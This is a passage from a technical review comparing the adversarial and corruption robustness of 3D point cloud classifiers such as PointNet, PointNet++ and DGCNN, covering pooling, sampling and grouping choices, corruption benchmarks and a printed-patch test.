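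Random FPS starts cause a similar problem for gradient attacks on PointNet++, because the gradient from one run is computed on a sample that the next run may not use. An attacker could average the gradients over many starts, but Tan and Kotthaus's attack does not.

DGCNN keeps its advantage on ModelNet40 even against better searches. SCP fooled both networks on every cloud but had to move almost twice as many points on DGCNN. SCP relies on gradients too, so this difference could also come partly from the search.

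### Which networks did the nudge study attack?

Zhao and colleagues took their networks from PyTorch Geometric, a software library for neural networks on graphs. They list the training settings and accuracies but not the layers, so the exact designs are uncertain.

The nudge study's "PointNet" may have been PointNet++, because the study describes it as sampling local points, which plain PointNet doesn't do. The library's example program for classifying ModelNet objects, *pointnet2_classification.py*, imports FPS and a search within a fixed radius. A tutorial that uses the library, *Point Cloud Classification*, also builds PointNet++. Both may be newer than the version used in the study, so they make the mix-up plausible but don't prove it.

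The reported accuracies are weak evidence for the opposite. The nudge study's PointNet reached 89.2% on ModelNet40, the same as the published figure for the full PointNet, while the single-radius PointNet++ reached 90.7%. Different training could easily account for a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

The low one-point success rate would make sense if the network was PointNet++, because Tan and Kotthaus's attack moved its point roughly ten times as far as the nudge attack did to fool PointNet++. If the program started FPS from a random point, that would also have undone some of the successful edits.

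However, changing the label would not resolve the whole disagreement. Kim et al. and Arya et al. both found PointNet++ easier to fool than DGCNN.

The nudge study's DGCNN may also differ from the original, which has four EdgeConv layers and ends with what Wang and colleagues describe as max/sum pooling. Debian's *edge_cnn.py*, a copy of the library's benchmark program for this type of network, imports only max pooling, and the library's EdgeConv layer takes the maximum over links by default. If Zhao and colleagues used this design, a single isolated point could set a channel of the final summary, with no sum or average to limit the effect.

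The number of layers is also unknown. In Kaolin, a different library, the number of EdgeConv layers in DGCNN is a setting, so a network called DGCNN may not have four. With fewer layers, a change would have fewer chances to spread through the neighbour lists, which would probably matter more for short moves than for an isolated point.

Max pooling alone is unlikely to have reversed the ranking. Hamdi and colleagues also describe their DGCNN as ending in max pooling, and it was the hardest of their four networks to fool.

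### Attack settings tuned on PointNet

Zhao and colleagues tuned their gradient attack on PointNet with ModelNet10, trying 54 combinations of step size and number of steps. They then used the best combination for each point budget on DGCNN and the other datasets. This should have favoured the attack on PointNet, but DGCNN was still more fragile. Tuning the attack separately for DGCNN would probably have widened the gap.

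Tuning may also explain some of DGCNN's advantage in the studies that found it harder to fool. Tan and Kotthaus chose their step size and the strength of their random jolts on PointNet. Kim and colleagues used PointNet as their main test network, and Arya and colleagues compared variants of their attack on it. The search settings in these studies may suit PointNet better than DGCNN, and such settings can change success rates by tens of percentage points.

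Chen and colleagues, by contrast, tuned their two attacks mainly on DGCNN. On ScanObjectNN, these were two of the three attacks that needed less total movement on DGCNN than on PointNet. On ModelNet40, however, even these two needed more movement on DGCNN, so tuning does not fully explain the disagreement.

### Clouds made for one network and tested on another

Transfer tests avoid misleading gradients in the second network, because the attacker never uses that network's gradients. But their results also disagree. In the nudge study, clouds with one point moved to fool PointNet fooled DGCNN more often than PointNet itself, whereas DGCNN and PointNet++ mostly resisted the one-point clouds Tan and Kotthaus made.

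Distance could explain both results. In Tan and Kotthaus's direct attacks, the point moved farther on DGCNN than on PointNet, and much farther still on PointNet++. Suppose that a cloud fools a second network only if its point has moved about as far as that network requires. Three of their transfer results then follow:

- Clouds made for PointNet fail on the other two networks because the point has not moved far enough.
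- Clouds made for DGCNN fail on PointNet++ for the same reason.
- Clouds made for PointNet++ fool DGCNN because the point has moved much farther than DGCNN requires.

The clouds in the nudge study had an average move of 1.68, almost exactly the distance in Tan and Kotthaus's attack on DGCNN. Judging by distance alone, these clouds should fool DGCNN fairly often. The direction of the move must matter too, so distance is only a rough explanation.

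Tan and Kotthaus's attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the cloud, whereas the nudge attack runs for a fixed number of steps and can push the cloud well past the boundary between two classes.

When the nudge study moved 150 points per cloud to fool PointNet, the altered clouds also changed 69.5% of DGCNN's predictions and 52.2% of the predictions of a second PointNet trained from different starting weights. DGCNN was again the more sensitive of the two. But if the study's "PointNet" was PointNet++, both results concern transfer from PointNet++ and provide little evidence about plain PointNet.

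Transfer was weaker when Hamdi and colleagues capped the moves at 0.18. DGCNN misclassified 6.8% of the clouds that the older attack made for PointNet, barely more than the 6.3% of unaltered clouds it already misclassified. AdvPC raised the rate to 22.4% by also requiring each altered cloud to fool PointNet after a second network had reconstructed its shape.

AdvPC clouds made for DGCNN transferred best to the single-radius PointNet++, where they succeeded in 64.4% of cases. Tan and Kotthaus found PointNet++ stable on clouds made for DGCNN, but those clouds had only one moved point. Many small shifts can alter patches all over an object, whereas an isolated point is often the only point in its patch. The two networks may therefore share a weakness to many small shifts but not to a single long move.

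### An experiment that would settle the ranking

The nudge study most likely found the reverse order because of the particular networks it attacked, but the published details are not enough to confirm this. A new comparison would need to hold the networks, the data and the limits on movement constant.

Researchers could train the original designs of PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN several times each and attack only test clouds that all of them classify correctly. The attacks would move up to 1, 10 or 30 points, with displacement caps from 0.05 to 2, the diameter of the unit sphere. If the most fragile network depends on how far the points move, the ranking should change as the cap rises.

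For each combination, they would run gradient attacks with many restarts, gradient-free searches, and clouds altered to fool other networks, with settings tuned separately for each network. A network would count as fooled on a cloud if any of these methods worked. Trying the same number of random moves would show how much the searches add. For PointNet++, an edit would count only if it worked for most FPS starting points. Repeating the tests on ScanObjectNN would show whether the networks rank the same way on scanned objects.

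If only one point can be moved, researchers could mostly replace the search method with a grid of positions to try. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about 4,200 positions inside the unit sphere. Moving each of the 1,024 points to every position would produce about 4.3 million altered clouds per object, while using 50 randomly chosen points would produce about 210,000. The grid could miss very small regions where the prediction changes, but it would test all three networks in the same way because it doesn't depend on gradients.

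## Experiments that replace one component of the network

Networks usually differ in several ways at once. DGCNN and PointNet, for example, have different neighbourhoods, depths and sometimes final pooling, so a gap between their success rates doesn't show which part caused it. A more direct way to find the cause is to replace one part and keep the rest of the design, the data and the test the same.

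One weakness of this method is that researchers usually retrain the network after replacing a component, which also changes the weights in the other layers. Another is that attack settings suited to the original component may be less effective against its replacement.

Most of these experiments used random corruption, such as stray points scattered around the object. This measures how well a network performs on bad data on average, but an attacker searches for the most harmful change. Only some of the pooling experiments and the tests of gather vectors, described below, included such a search.

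### Replacing max pooling in PointNet

Tan and Kotthaus replaced PointNet's final max pooling with three alternatives and ran their one-point attack on each version.

| Final pooling | Clean accuracy | One-point success rate | Approximate accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 87.1% | 98.7% | 1% |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% | 46% |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% | 64% |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% | 74% |

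The last column is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. Average pooling lowers accuracy on clean clouds by 3.3 percentage points and raises it under attack by about 45, so it gives better overall accuracy if an attacker alters more than about 7% of the clouds. Median pooling beats average pooling only if the attacker alters more than about a quarter of them.

With average pooling, the attack also had to move points farther. The average Hausdorff distance of the altered clouds was 2.96, compared with about 0.85 for max pooling. Two points inside the unit sphere are never more than 2 apart, so many of these moves must have taken the point outside it. The longer moves fit the earlier bound, which limits one point's effect on a mean to a thousandth of its possible effect on a maximum.

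The result for sum pooling is harder to explain. Every cloud has 1,024 points, so the sum is always 1,024 times the average, and the next layer can cancel that factor with smaller weights. The sum and average versions can therefore compute the same functions, yet the attack succeeded on 44.8% of clouds for one and 16.7% for the other. The difference must come from training or from how well the attack's settings suited each network. Tan and Kotthaus tuned those settings on the version with max pooling. The drop from 98.7% to 44.8% is about twice as large as the gap between the sum and average versions, but part of the drop could have the same causes.

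### How many points the prediction depends on

Tan and Kotthaus suggest that a network is harder to fool when its prediction depends on more points. They used integrated gradients to estimate each point's contribution and the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the contributions were. The coefficient is 0 if all points contribute equally and close to 1 if a single point contributes almost everything.

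| Final pooling | Gini coefficient | Points that support the prediction | Points among the strongest contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.91 | 397 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.53 | 719 | 6.7 |
| Sum | 0.49 | 868 | 11.9 |
| Median | 0.57 | 548 | 2.4 |

The results for max, average and sum pooling fit the idea that the attack succeeds less often when the points contribute more evenly. Median pooling does not fit, because the attack almost never worked against it even though its contributions are slightly less even than those of average pooling and fewer points support the prediction.

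Tan and Kotthaus attribute this to the median's insensitivity to extreme values. A point's contribution at its current position can differ from the damage it could do elsewhere.

The attack may also have searched poorly. A point affects a channel's median smoothly only while its value is in the middle of the list. Once the value leaves the middle, the gradient for that channel drops to zero and no longer guides the attack. The few successful edits had an average Hausdorff distance of only 0.096, perhaps because the attack worked only on clouds that were already close to another class. But a success rate of 0.9% is about seven clouds, too few to estimate the typical distance well. A gradient-free search on the same network would show how much of the median's apparent protection is real.

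### Small moves of every point

Median pooling performed worst when an attack could move every point slightly. Sun, Koenig and colleagues compared pooling rules in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020). They used adversarial training, which trains a network on clouds that an attack has altered. The attack could change each coordinate of every point by up to 0.05, and it took 7 steps per cloud during training and 200 during testing.

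| Final pooling in PointNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| PMA (attention) | 73.9% | 25.4% |
| FSPool (sorting) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool (sorting) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym (sorting) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

The median also came last among max, sum and median pooling in two other networks, DeepSets and DSS. Sun and colleagues found that an attack needs many more steps to raise the loss of a median-pooled network. The seven steps used in training were therefore too few to find the most harmful clouds, so the network didn't learn to resist them. The need for more steps could also have made the median look stronger in the one-point experiment.

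The median also helps less here in principle. A few extreme values can have little effect on it, but if every value in a channel rises by the same amount, the median rises by that amount too.

Max pooling has a different problem in training, because only one point per channel receives a gradient and the network learns nothing from the channel's other 1,023 values.

DeepSym, which Sun and colleagues designed, uses all the values. It passes each point's features through a linear layer and sorts the values in each channel from largest to smallest. The same small network, with layers of width 512, 128, 32, 8 and 1, then turns each channel's sorted list into a single number. Because the lists are sorted, the order of the points doesn't matter.

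When training used 20 attack steps per cloud instead of 7, DeepSym reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 18.5% for max pooling. DeepSym did not reduce clean accuracy in the main comparison, but it took about 40% longer to classify a cloud and had about 70% more trainable parameters.

Sun and colleagues did not limit the number of moved points, so their results don't show how DeepSym handles a single point moved a long way. Its design alone doesn't protect against this, because the small network could learn to use only the first value in each sorted list, which would make DeepSym equivalent to max pooling.

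### Pooling by the most common value

Mukhaimar and colleagues proposed pooling by the mode, the value around which most points cluster. For each channel, their histogram version divides the range from −10 to 10 into 70 bins and outputs the position of the bin with the most points. A second version uses RANSAC, a method that tries candidate values and keeps the one with the most other values close to it.

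Moving one point can lower one bin's count by one and raise another's by one, so the histogram's output does not change if the fullest bin leads every other bin by at least three points. If 30 points move, a lead of 61 is enough. If the lead is smaller, the output can jump to a distant bin, so the worst-case change is still large.

With histogram pooling, PointNet's accuracy on clean ModelNet40 clouds fell from 87% to 84%. The network still classified about 70% of clouds correctly when they contained half as many stray points as object points.

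Mukhaimar and colleagues found a larger benefit when PointNet labeled the parts of an object. They measured the overlap between predicted and true parts with a score where 1 is perfect, counting only the genuine points.

| Final pooling | No stray points | 5% stray points | 20% stray points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Histogram | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| RANSAC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
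| Truncated quadratic | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Truncated quadratic pooling finds a central value while limiting the influence of values far from it. It matched max pooling's accuracy on clean objects, so robust pooling doesn't always reduce accuracy. However, it took two minutes in one timing test, while histogram and max pooling each took three seconds.

The histogram's advantage over max pooling was less consistent when the clutter came from real backgrounds. On ScanObjectNN, adding 200 background points reduced accuracy from 84% to 75% with max pooling but only from 80% to 79% with the histogram. When the clouds included all the background points, max pooling was again more accurate, at 73% compared with 70%.

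All these tests used clutter or random stray points. An attacker who knew the pooling rule could look for channels in which two bins have nearly equal counts. Ordinary gradients would be of little help, because a tiny move usually leaves every count unchanged. A gradient attack could therefore make histogram pooling look safer than it is.

### Average pooling did not help a transformer

Zheng and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling in PCT, the Point Cloud Transformer, a different network from the Point Transformer described earlier. They tested it with strong random noise and stray points. The average error on corrupted clouds rose from 51.9% to 52.7%, and the error on clean clouds rose from 8.1% to 8.8%.

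Average pooling did help when the network encoded the points differently. With fixed sines and cosines of the coordinates in place of the learned input features, the error was 47.7% with max pooling and 37.7% with average pooling. When the attention layers also kept their random starting weights, the errors were 39.3% and 23.3%. This last version had a clean error of 15.6%, almost twice that of the original PCT.

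Attention probably explains part of the difference from plain PointNet. PCT's attention layers mix information between points before pooling, so a stray point can change many of the values that enter the average, not just its own. We can therefore infer little about the effect on the whole network from the bound for average pooling.

### Replacing farthest-point sampling

Wu and colleagues tested three ways to choose anchors in PCT: FPS, uniform random sampling and density-aware sampling. For the density-aware method, let S_i be the set of the k points nearest to point p_i, with k = 5, and let N be the number of points in the cloud. The method computes

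d_i = (1/k) Σ_{j in S_i} ‖p_i − p_j‖

t = (1/N) Σ_i d_i

w_i = the number of points j in S_i with ‖p_i − p_j‖ < t

Here d_i is a point's average distance to its nearest neighbours, and t is the average of d_i over the cloud. Each point's chance of selection is proportional to its weight w_i, which ranges from 0 to 5.

On the imaginary sphere with 1,024 points, t would be about 0.10. A point farther than that from all the others has weight zero, so the method never selects it, whereas FPS is certain to select a point whose distance from all the others exceeds about 0.17. Moving one point barely changes t, because t averages over the whole cloud. About 8% of ordinary surface points would also get weight zero, because random sampling left them without a close neighbour.

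Wu and colleagues measured the error on ModelNet40-C, a version of the ModelNet40 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

| Network | Sampling | Clean error | Error on corrupted clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | FPS | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| PCT | uniform random | 7.7% | 19.6% |
| PCT | density-aware | 7.3% | 18.4% |
| PointMLP | FPS | 7.1% | 32.2% |
| PointMLP | density-aware | 7.1% | 28.0% |
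| CurveNet | FPS | 6.9% | 24.3% |
| CurveNet | density-aware | 6.6% | 23.1% |

All three PCT versions include an extra training term that makes attention focus on fewer points. PCT with FPS had an error of 25.5% without that term and 21.7% with it, so changing the sampling method accounts for only the further drop to 18.4%.

Most of that improvement came from replacing FPS. Uniform random sampling reduced the error by 2.1 percentage points, and weighting by density reduced it by another 1.2. Uniform sampling ignores density, but if it keeps half the points, it drops any given outlier with probability one half. The density weights also recovered most of the clean accuracy that uniform sampling lost.

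PointMLP improved most, by 4.2 percentage points. The CurveNet result is much weaker evidence, because elsewhere in the paper Wu and colleagues give a second figure for unmodified CurveNet, 22.7%, which is better than the 23.1% with density-aware sampling.

The method also helped less when the training data was better. When Wu and colleagues trained PCT on clouds that combined parts of different objects, density-aware sampling and the extra training term together reduced the error only from 16.3% to 15.9%.

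None of these experiments included an attacker. One isolated point can't become an anchor, but six moved points could get around the rule. If they form a tight cluster away from the surface, each has five close neighbours and gets the maximum weight of 5. Ordinary points on the sphere have an average weight of about 2.5, so each point in the cluster would be about twice as likely as an ordinary point to be drawn at any one step.

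### Moving the anchors after sampling

Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *PointASNL*, kept FPS but let the network adjust each anchor's position. The network finds the anchor's nearest neighbours (12 in the classifier), compares their features by attention and gives each neighbour a positive weight. The weights add up to 1. The new anchor is the weighted average of the neighbours' positions:

x_i* = Σ_k w_k x_{i,k}

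A second set of weights combines their features in the same way.

An isolated anchor's neighbours lie mostly on the surface, so averaging its position with theirs pulls it back towards the object. With equal weights, and the anchor counted as one of the 12 points, it would move 11/12 of the way to the centre of the other 11. But the network learns the weights and can leave most of the weight on the isolated anchor. Training also penalises first-layer anchors that are too close together, and Yan and colleagues say this penalty keeps them from moving too far.

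On clean ModelNet40 clouds, the adjustment made almost no difference. Accuracy stayed at 93.2% in the full network, fell from 93.0% to 92.8% in a version based on PointNet++, and rose from 92.9% to 93.1% in one based on DGCNN. The adjustment helped more on ScanNet, a set of real indoor scans in which the network labels every point, where it raised the full network's overlap score from 60.8% to 63.5%.

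Yan and colleagues also replaced randomly chosen points with noise at test time and found that the network was more robust with the adjustment than without it. This test more closely resembles moving a few points, but the noise was random. Kim and colleagues attacked only the complete PointASNL, not a version without the adjustment, so the adjustment's effect against a deliberate attack is unknown.

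### Changing how points form neighbourhoods

There is less evidence on grouping. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, k, in DGCNN and compared fixed with rebuilt graphs, they reported accuracy only on clean clouds. They suggest that accuracy falls above k = 20 because straight-line distance no longer matches distance along the surface. For example, a point on one side of a thin panel can then have neighbours on the other.

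*Learning Graph-Convolutional Representations for Point Cloud Denoising* (2020) includes both comparisons on noisy clouds. Rebuilding the graph from learned features gave better results than keeping the original neighbours, and using more neighbours helped up to a limit. However, that network removes noise instead of classifying objects, and every point in its input is slightly displaced. Rebuilding the graph could help with denoising and still spread the effect of a single moved point.

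Mukhaimar and colleagues changed the grouping inside a DGCNN classifier. All their versions used histogram pooling.

| Network | Clean | 50% stray points | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN with kNN | 84% | 39% | 30% |
| DGCNN with a limit on neighbour distance | 85% | 51% | 39% |
| DGCNN with only two convolution layers | 85% | 70% | 63% |
| Plain PointNet | 84% | 69% | 70% |

The distance limit was 0.25 in the first layer and 2 in the later ones. It raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on clouds with stray points and by 9 on clouds with noise, without lowering accuracy on clean clouds. This is the most direct support here for the idea that kNN does harm by including distant neighbours in a point's group.

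Using fewer layers helped even more. Histogram pooling should ignore many of the stray points' own features, so much of the remaining damage probably came from changes to the features of genuine points. More layers would spread those changes further. The result therefore supports spreading over dilution as the explanation when a cloud contains many stray points. It is weaker evidence about a single moved point, which may not be in any other point's neighbour list.

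None of these grouping experiments used an attack that moves a few points, so our understanding of how k, rebuilding the graph and limiting neighbour distance affect such attacks is still theoretical.

### Ignoring patches that point to the wrong centre

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Robust 3D Point Recognition via Gather-Vector Guidance*, added a check to PointNet++ that runs after grouping. For each patch, the network predicts a gather vector, which should point from the patch to the centre of the whole object. If x_i is the centre of the patch and v_i is its gather vector, the predicted object centre is

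c_i = x_i + v_i

The network does not use the patch if c_i is too far from the object's actual centre, on the assumption that an altered patch will often give a wrong prediction.

The check reduced the success rate of one gradient attack from 94.37% to 75.69%. Sun and colleagues then set the check's distance limit to 0.08 and designed attacks that also target the gather vectors. When each coordinate could change by up to 0.01, the network's accuracy was 30.6% under the ordinary attack and 17.9% under an attack on the gather vectors alone. When each coordinate could change by up to 0.05, the accuracies were 5.4% and 0%, respectively.

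Sun and colleagues also tested attacks that limited the total length of all the moves instead of the change to each coordinate. Such attacks tend to concentrate on the points with the largest gradients, so they are closer to moving a few points. At the tightest limit, accuracy was 25.2% under the ordinary attack and 7.5% under one that took the gather vectors into account, so much of the apparent protection had come from testing with attacks that ignored those vectors.

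The check could still work well against one isolated point. In single-radius PointNet++, an isolated patch has the same features wherever it lies. If the gather vector depends only on those features, it is also the same everywhere, so the predicted centre is right only when the point is near one spot. With a distance limit of 0.08, the network would accept the patch in only about 0.05% of the unit sphere's volume. An attacker who knew the network could calculate that spot, but would have little freedom to choose a position that changes the predicted class. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report a one-point attack on this network.

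## Tests on corrupted and physically scanned point clouds

Corruption benchmarks measure how well networks handle random damage, such as errors a faulty sensor might introduce. Most of their tests alter hundreds of points, but one adds only 10 to 50 stray points, which is close to the number of points that may be changed in the attack experiments.

### ModelNet-C and ModelNet40-C

Ren and colleagues built ModelNet-C by applying seven simple corruptions to the ModelNet40 test set, each at five levels of severity.

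| Corruption | What it does | Mildest to most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | stretches or shrinks each axis by a random factor | up to 1.6, up to 2.0 |
| Rotate | turns the object about each axis | up to 6°, up to 30° |
| Jitter | adds random noise to every coordinate | standard deviation 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Drop Global | removes points at random | 25% to 75% of the points |
| Drop Local | removes points in one to eight clusters | 100 to 500 points |
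| Add Global | adds points anywhere inside the unit sphere | 10 to 50 points |
| Add Local | adds clusters around points on the object | 100 to 500 points |

Networks may not train on these corruptions. Their score for each one is relative to DGCNN:

relative error = (network's error summed over the five levels) / (DGCNN's error summed over the five levels)

DGCNN therefore always scores 1.00, and lower is better.

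*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents ModelNet40-C and reports plain error rates. Of the benchmark's fifteen corruptions, five change point density (for example, by simulating a view from one side), five add noise, and five rotate, shear or bend the object.

### Stray points

With stray points added anywhere in the sphere, the relative error on ModelNet-C was 2.98 for PointNet, 1.00 for DGCNN and 0.61 for PointNet++. PointNet's accuracy fell from 90.7% on clean clouds to 12.1%, DGCNN's from 92.6% to 70.5%, and PointNet++'s from 93.0% to 81.9%.

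PointNet's sharp drop in accuracy fits the earlier argument that added points can harm a max-pooled network more than missing ones. Its accuracy was still 87.6% when the benchmark deleted between a quarter and three quarters of the points in each cloud.

Judging by these figures, the network that the nudge study called PointNet behaved much more like PointNet++. Zhao and colleagues moved ten random points by roughly 1.1 each, and their network kept an accuracy of 78%. On ModelNet-C, PointNet averaged 12.1% over five levels, so its accuracy cannot have exceeded 60.5% even at the mildest level, which also has ten stray points. PointNet++ averaged 81.9%. The comparison is inexact because the two tests use different training and place their points differently.

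PointNet++ did well even though FPS tends to select stray points. In the imaginary sphere, about half of the interior is more than 0.2 from the surface, so a stray point there becomes an isolated anchor at the first level. The benchmark result agrees with the earlier analysis, which found that selecting an outlier does little damage if the network groups it with no other points.

Both teams credit ball query, because its fixed radius keeps distant points out of a patch, while kNN always takes k neighbors, however distant. Sun, Zhang and colleagues cite RSCNN, a convolutional network that also uses ball query. When they scattered random points through the cube around the object, the error was 18.3% for RSCNN and 18.6% for PointNet++, compared with 53.1% for DGCNN and 93.6% for PointNet.

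### Newer networks

*Structure-First Point Cloud Learning with Mapper Region Graphs* (You, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for older and newer networks retrained under one protocol. One of its benchmarks, ScanObjectNN-C, applies the same seven kinds of corruption to real scans. The table gives accuracy with stray points added. PointNeXt is a modernised PointNet++, shown in its larger version.

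| Network | FPS | Grouping | ModelNet-C | ScanObjectNN-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | yes | ball query | 70.9% | 43.1% |
| PointNeXt | yes | ball query | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| PointMLP | yes | kNN | 37.0% | not reported |
| DGCNN | no | kNN | 30.9% | 27.9% |
| Point Transformer, first version | yes | kNN | 14.7% | 24.8% |
| PointNet | no | none | 13.8% | not reported |

Networks that use FPS appear near both ends of the table, so the grouping rule predicts the result better than the sampling rule does. FPS may do the most harm when combined with kNN. PointMLP, which uses both, gained the most when density-aware sampling replaced FPS.

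Newer designs are not always more robust. The first Point Transformer did only slightly better than PointNet on ModelNet-C. PointNeXt did worse on ModelNet-C than PointNet++, the network it modernises, but better on real scans.

Mapper-GNN, the network that You and colleagues propose, cuts the cloud into overlapping regions and clusters the points in each one. It ignores points that the clustering step labels as noise. This should remove many isolated points, yet the network's accuracy with stray points was 57.0%, below that of PointNet++.

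The size of the gap between ball query and kNN is much less certain than its direction. DGCNN scored 70.5% in the original ModelNet-C tests but 30.9% in the retest. The figures from You et al. are also far lower for simple rescaling (71.5% for DGCNN instead of 90.6%), so differences in training or data preparation probably affect the whole comparison.

### Missing regions

Removing parts of the object reversed the ranking in the original ModelNet-C tests. PointNet++ had the highest relative error of any architecture, 1.80, and its accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 79.3% for DGCNN. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the fixed radius of ball query, which leaves points at the edge of a hole with fewer neighbours, while kNN replaces the lost neighbours with the nearest remaining points.

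Other tests do not support this. In the retest by You and colleagues, PointNet++ and DGCNN tied at 67.7% on ModelNet-C and were almost equal on real scans, at 54.2% and 53.8%. On ModelNet40-C, PointNet++ had a lower error than DGCNN when clusters of 50 points were missing (10.7% compared with 15.4%).

The size of the holes could explain part of the conflict. On the imaginary sphere, a hole of 50 points has a radius of about 0.44. ModelNet-C can remove 500 points in a single cluster, which would leave a hole of radius 1.4. Small holes may leave most balls with enough points, while a very large one removes so much of the shape that other differences between the networks matter too. But the retest used ModelNet-C itself and still produced a tie, so training must also matter.

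Simulated scans from one side were harder than either kind of hole. On the version of ModelNet40-C that imitates a LiDAR (a laser scanner), six networks had an average error of 71.6%. DGCNN's error was 81.0%, PointNet++'s was 66.5%, and PointNet's was lowest at 54.9%. The advantage of kNN for missing regions therefore looks more like a feature of one set of trained networks than a general property of kNN.

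### Short shifts of some points

The impulse noise corruption in ModelNet40-C shifts a subset of the points by 0.05, about the usual spacing between points. It resembles a sparse attack with a tight displacement limit, except that the points aren't chosen to cause errors.

| Corruption in ModelNet40-C | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some points shift by 0.05 | 29.1% | 35.1% | 24.9% |
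| Random points added throughout the cube | 93.6% | 18.6% | 53.1% |

These are error rates, and PointNet++ has the highest of the three with short shifts and by far the lowest with stray points. Similarly, in the attack experiments, PointNet++ was easier to fool than DGCNN with edits close to the surface but harder to fool with one distant point. The order of the networks by fragility therefore depends on how the points are changed, which a single ranking would not show.

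Ball query may make networks more sensitive to short shifts, because a shifted point can cross the edge of a ball. RSCNN, which uses ball query, had the highest error of the six networks, 46.2%. But PCT, which uses kNN, also had a high error, 39.1%, so ball query cannot be the whole explanation.

### Self-attention, adaptive kernels and frequency grouping

Ren and colleagues also compared networks by how they process features after grouping. PCT, which uses self-attention, had an average relative error of 0.93 over the seven corruptions. It did especially well when random points were missing (0.53), and Ren and colleagues suggest that attention helps by relating distant parts of the object. When clusters of points were added, PCT did worse than DGCNN (1.39).

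Adaptive kernels made networks more sensitive to corruption. The weights in these layers depend on the input, such as the positions of the points, so a corrupted point changes both the data and the weights that process it. RSCNN, which uses adaptive kernels, had an average relative error of 1.13, compared with 1.07 for PointNet++. Both use ball query. PAConv, which also uses adaptive kernels, had an average of 1.10, compared with 1.00 for DGCNN. Both use kNN.

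Frequency grouping separates points where features change sharply, such as those on edges and corners, from points in smoother areas. GDANet, which uses this grouping, scored 0.89. CurveNet scored 0.93 on average but 1.35 when stray points were added, perhaps because one of its learned curves can extend off the object to an outlier.

Ren and colleagues then combined kNN, frequency grouping and self-attention in a new network, RPC. It had the lowest average relative error, 0.86. But with stray points its error was 0.93, much higher than the 0.61 of the much older PointNet++. A network with a lower average error over many corruptions can therefore be worse at handling a few distant points.

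Despite its adjustable anchors, PointASNL had a relative error of 0.96 with stray points, hardly better than DGCNN's. Its relative error with jitter was much lower, at 0.69.

### Large pre-trained networks

Some recent networks learn from large collections of 3D data, sometimes with matching images and text, before training on ModelNet40. Li, Ma and Yin (2026) tested four of them in *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification*. With random points added throughout the cube, the error was 36.7% for Point-BERT and 35.5% for Point-MAE, but 12.9% for ULIP-2 and 14.1% for Uni3D-B. The last two did better than PointNet++ without any special protection.

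Li and colleagues also removed the points, or patches of points, that supply the most maxima in the final pooling. On ULIP-2, this alone reduced the average error on ModelNet40-C from 24.1% to 17.6%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The result shows that much of the error came from a few inputs that dominated the maxima. This evidence is more direct than a comparison between architectures because the test removes the suspected cause within one network.

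The benefit carried over only partly to real scans. Li and colleagues' complete method, which also keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and filters features, lowered the average relative error on ScanObjectNN-C for ULIP-2 and Uni3D-B but raised it for Point-BERT and Point-MAE. For Point-MAE, accuracy on uncorrupted scans fell from 84.3% to 77.6%. In a cluttered or partial scan, the most influential points may often be the ones that identify the object.

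### Random damage is not an attack

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the design choices they compared. PointNet++ and DGCNN differ in sampling, grouping and depth, so the benchmark doesn't show that ball query alone causes the gap between them. A cleaner test would train PointNet++ twice, once with each grouping rule, and test both versions with the same stray points added.

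These tests did not search for the worst case. Ren and colleagues left out attacks, which can do much more harm, because they wanted to measure performance under ordinary damage. Adding 10 to 50 random stray points lowered PointNet++'s accuracy by 11 percentage points, whereas Arya and colleagues' attack fooled it on 56.5% of clouds by adding 25 points, all within 0.1 of the surface.

*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) criticises both benchmarks for testing corruptions one at a time and for reporting no significance tests. With 2,468 test clouds, sampling error is at most about one percentage point, which is too small to explain the large gaps. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. Ren and colleagues measured a relative error of 1.93 for pre-trained Point-BERT with stray points, while Li and colleagues measured 1.09 for the same design.

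*ModelNet40-E* (2025) argues that synthetic noise often misses the complexity of real sensing. This is a fair criticism, but benchmarks that use synthetic corruptions still have some predictive value. Ren and colleagues found that networks with lower error on ModelNet-C also tended to be more accurate on ScanObjectNN's real scans, while accuracy on clean ModelNet40 was almost unrelated to accuracy on those scans.

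### A printed patch

Tang and colleagues tested their SCP attack on physical objects. They constrained the attack to choose points that lay close together, 3D-printed the altered region as a patch and attached it to a printed copy of the object. They then rescanned the object, resampled the scan and classified the resulting point cloud with PointNet. PointNet classified the unpatched objects correctly but misclassified the patched ones.

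The demonstration shows that a local change of shape can survive printing and scanning. Tang and colleagues give no success rate or number of objects for it. SCP's 100% success on digital clouds does not apply here, because the attack normally chooses its points freely. They also report no control with a harmless patch of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the attack's design and how much from sticking something onto the object.

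Single points are much harder to control than a patch. A digital attack can leave a point hanging in empty space, but a printed object needs material to hold it there. Suppose an attacker wants one point away from the imaginary sphere and adds a rod 0.5 long and 0.02 thick to place it at the tip. If the resampling step draws 1,024 points evenly from the surface, an average of two or three will land on the rod, at random places along its length.

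Resampling can also miss a small feature altogether. If the feature makes up 1/1,024 of the surface, it receives one point on average, but the chance of receiving none is

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 37%

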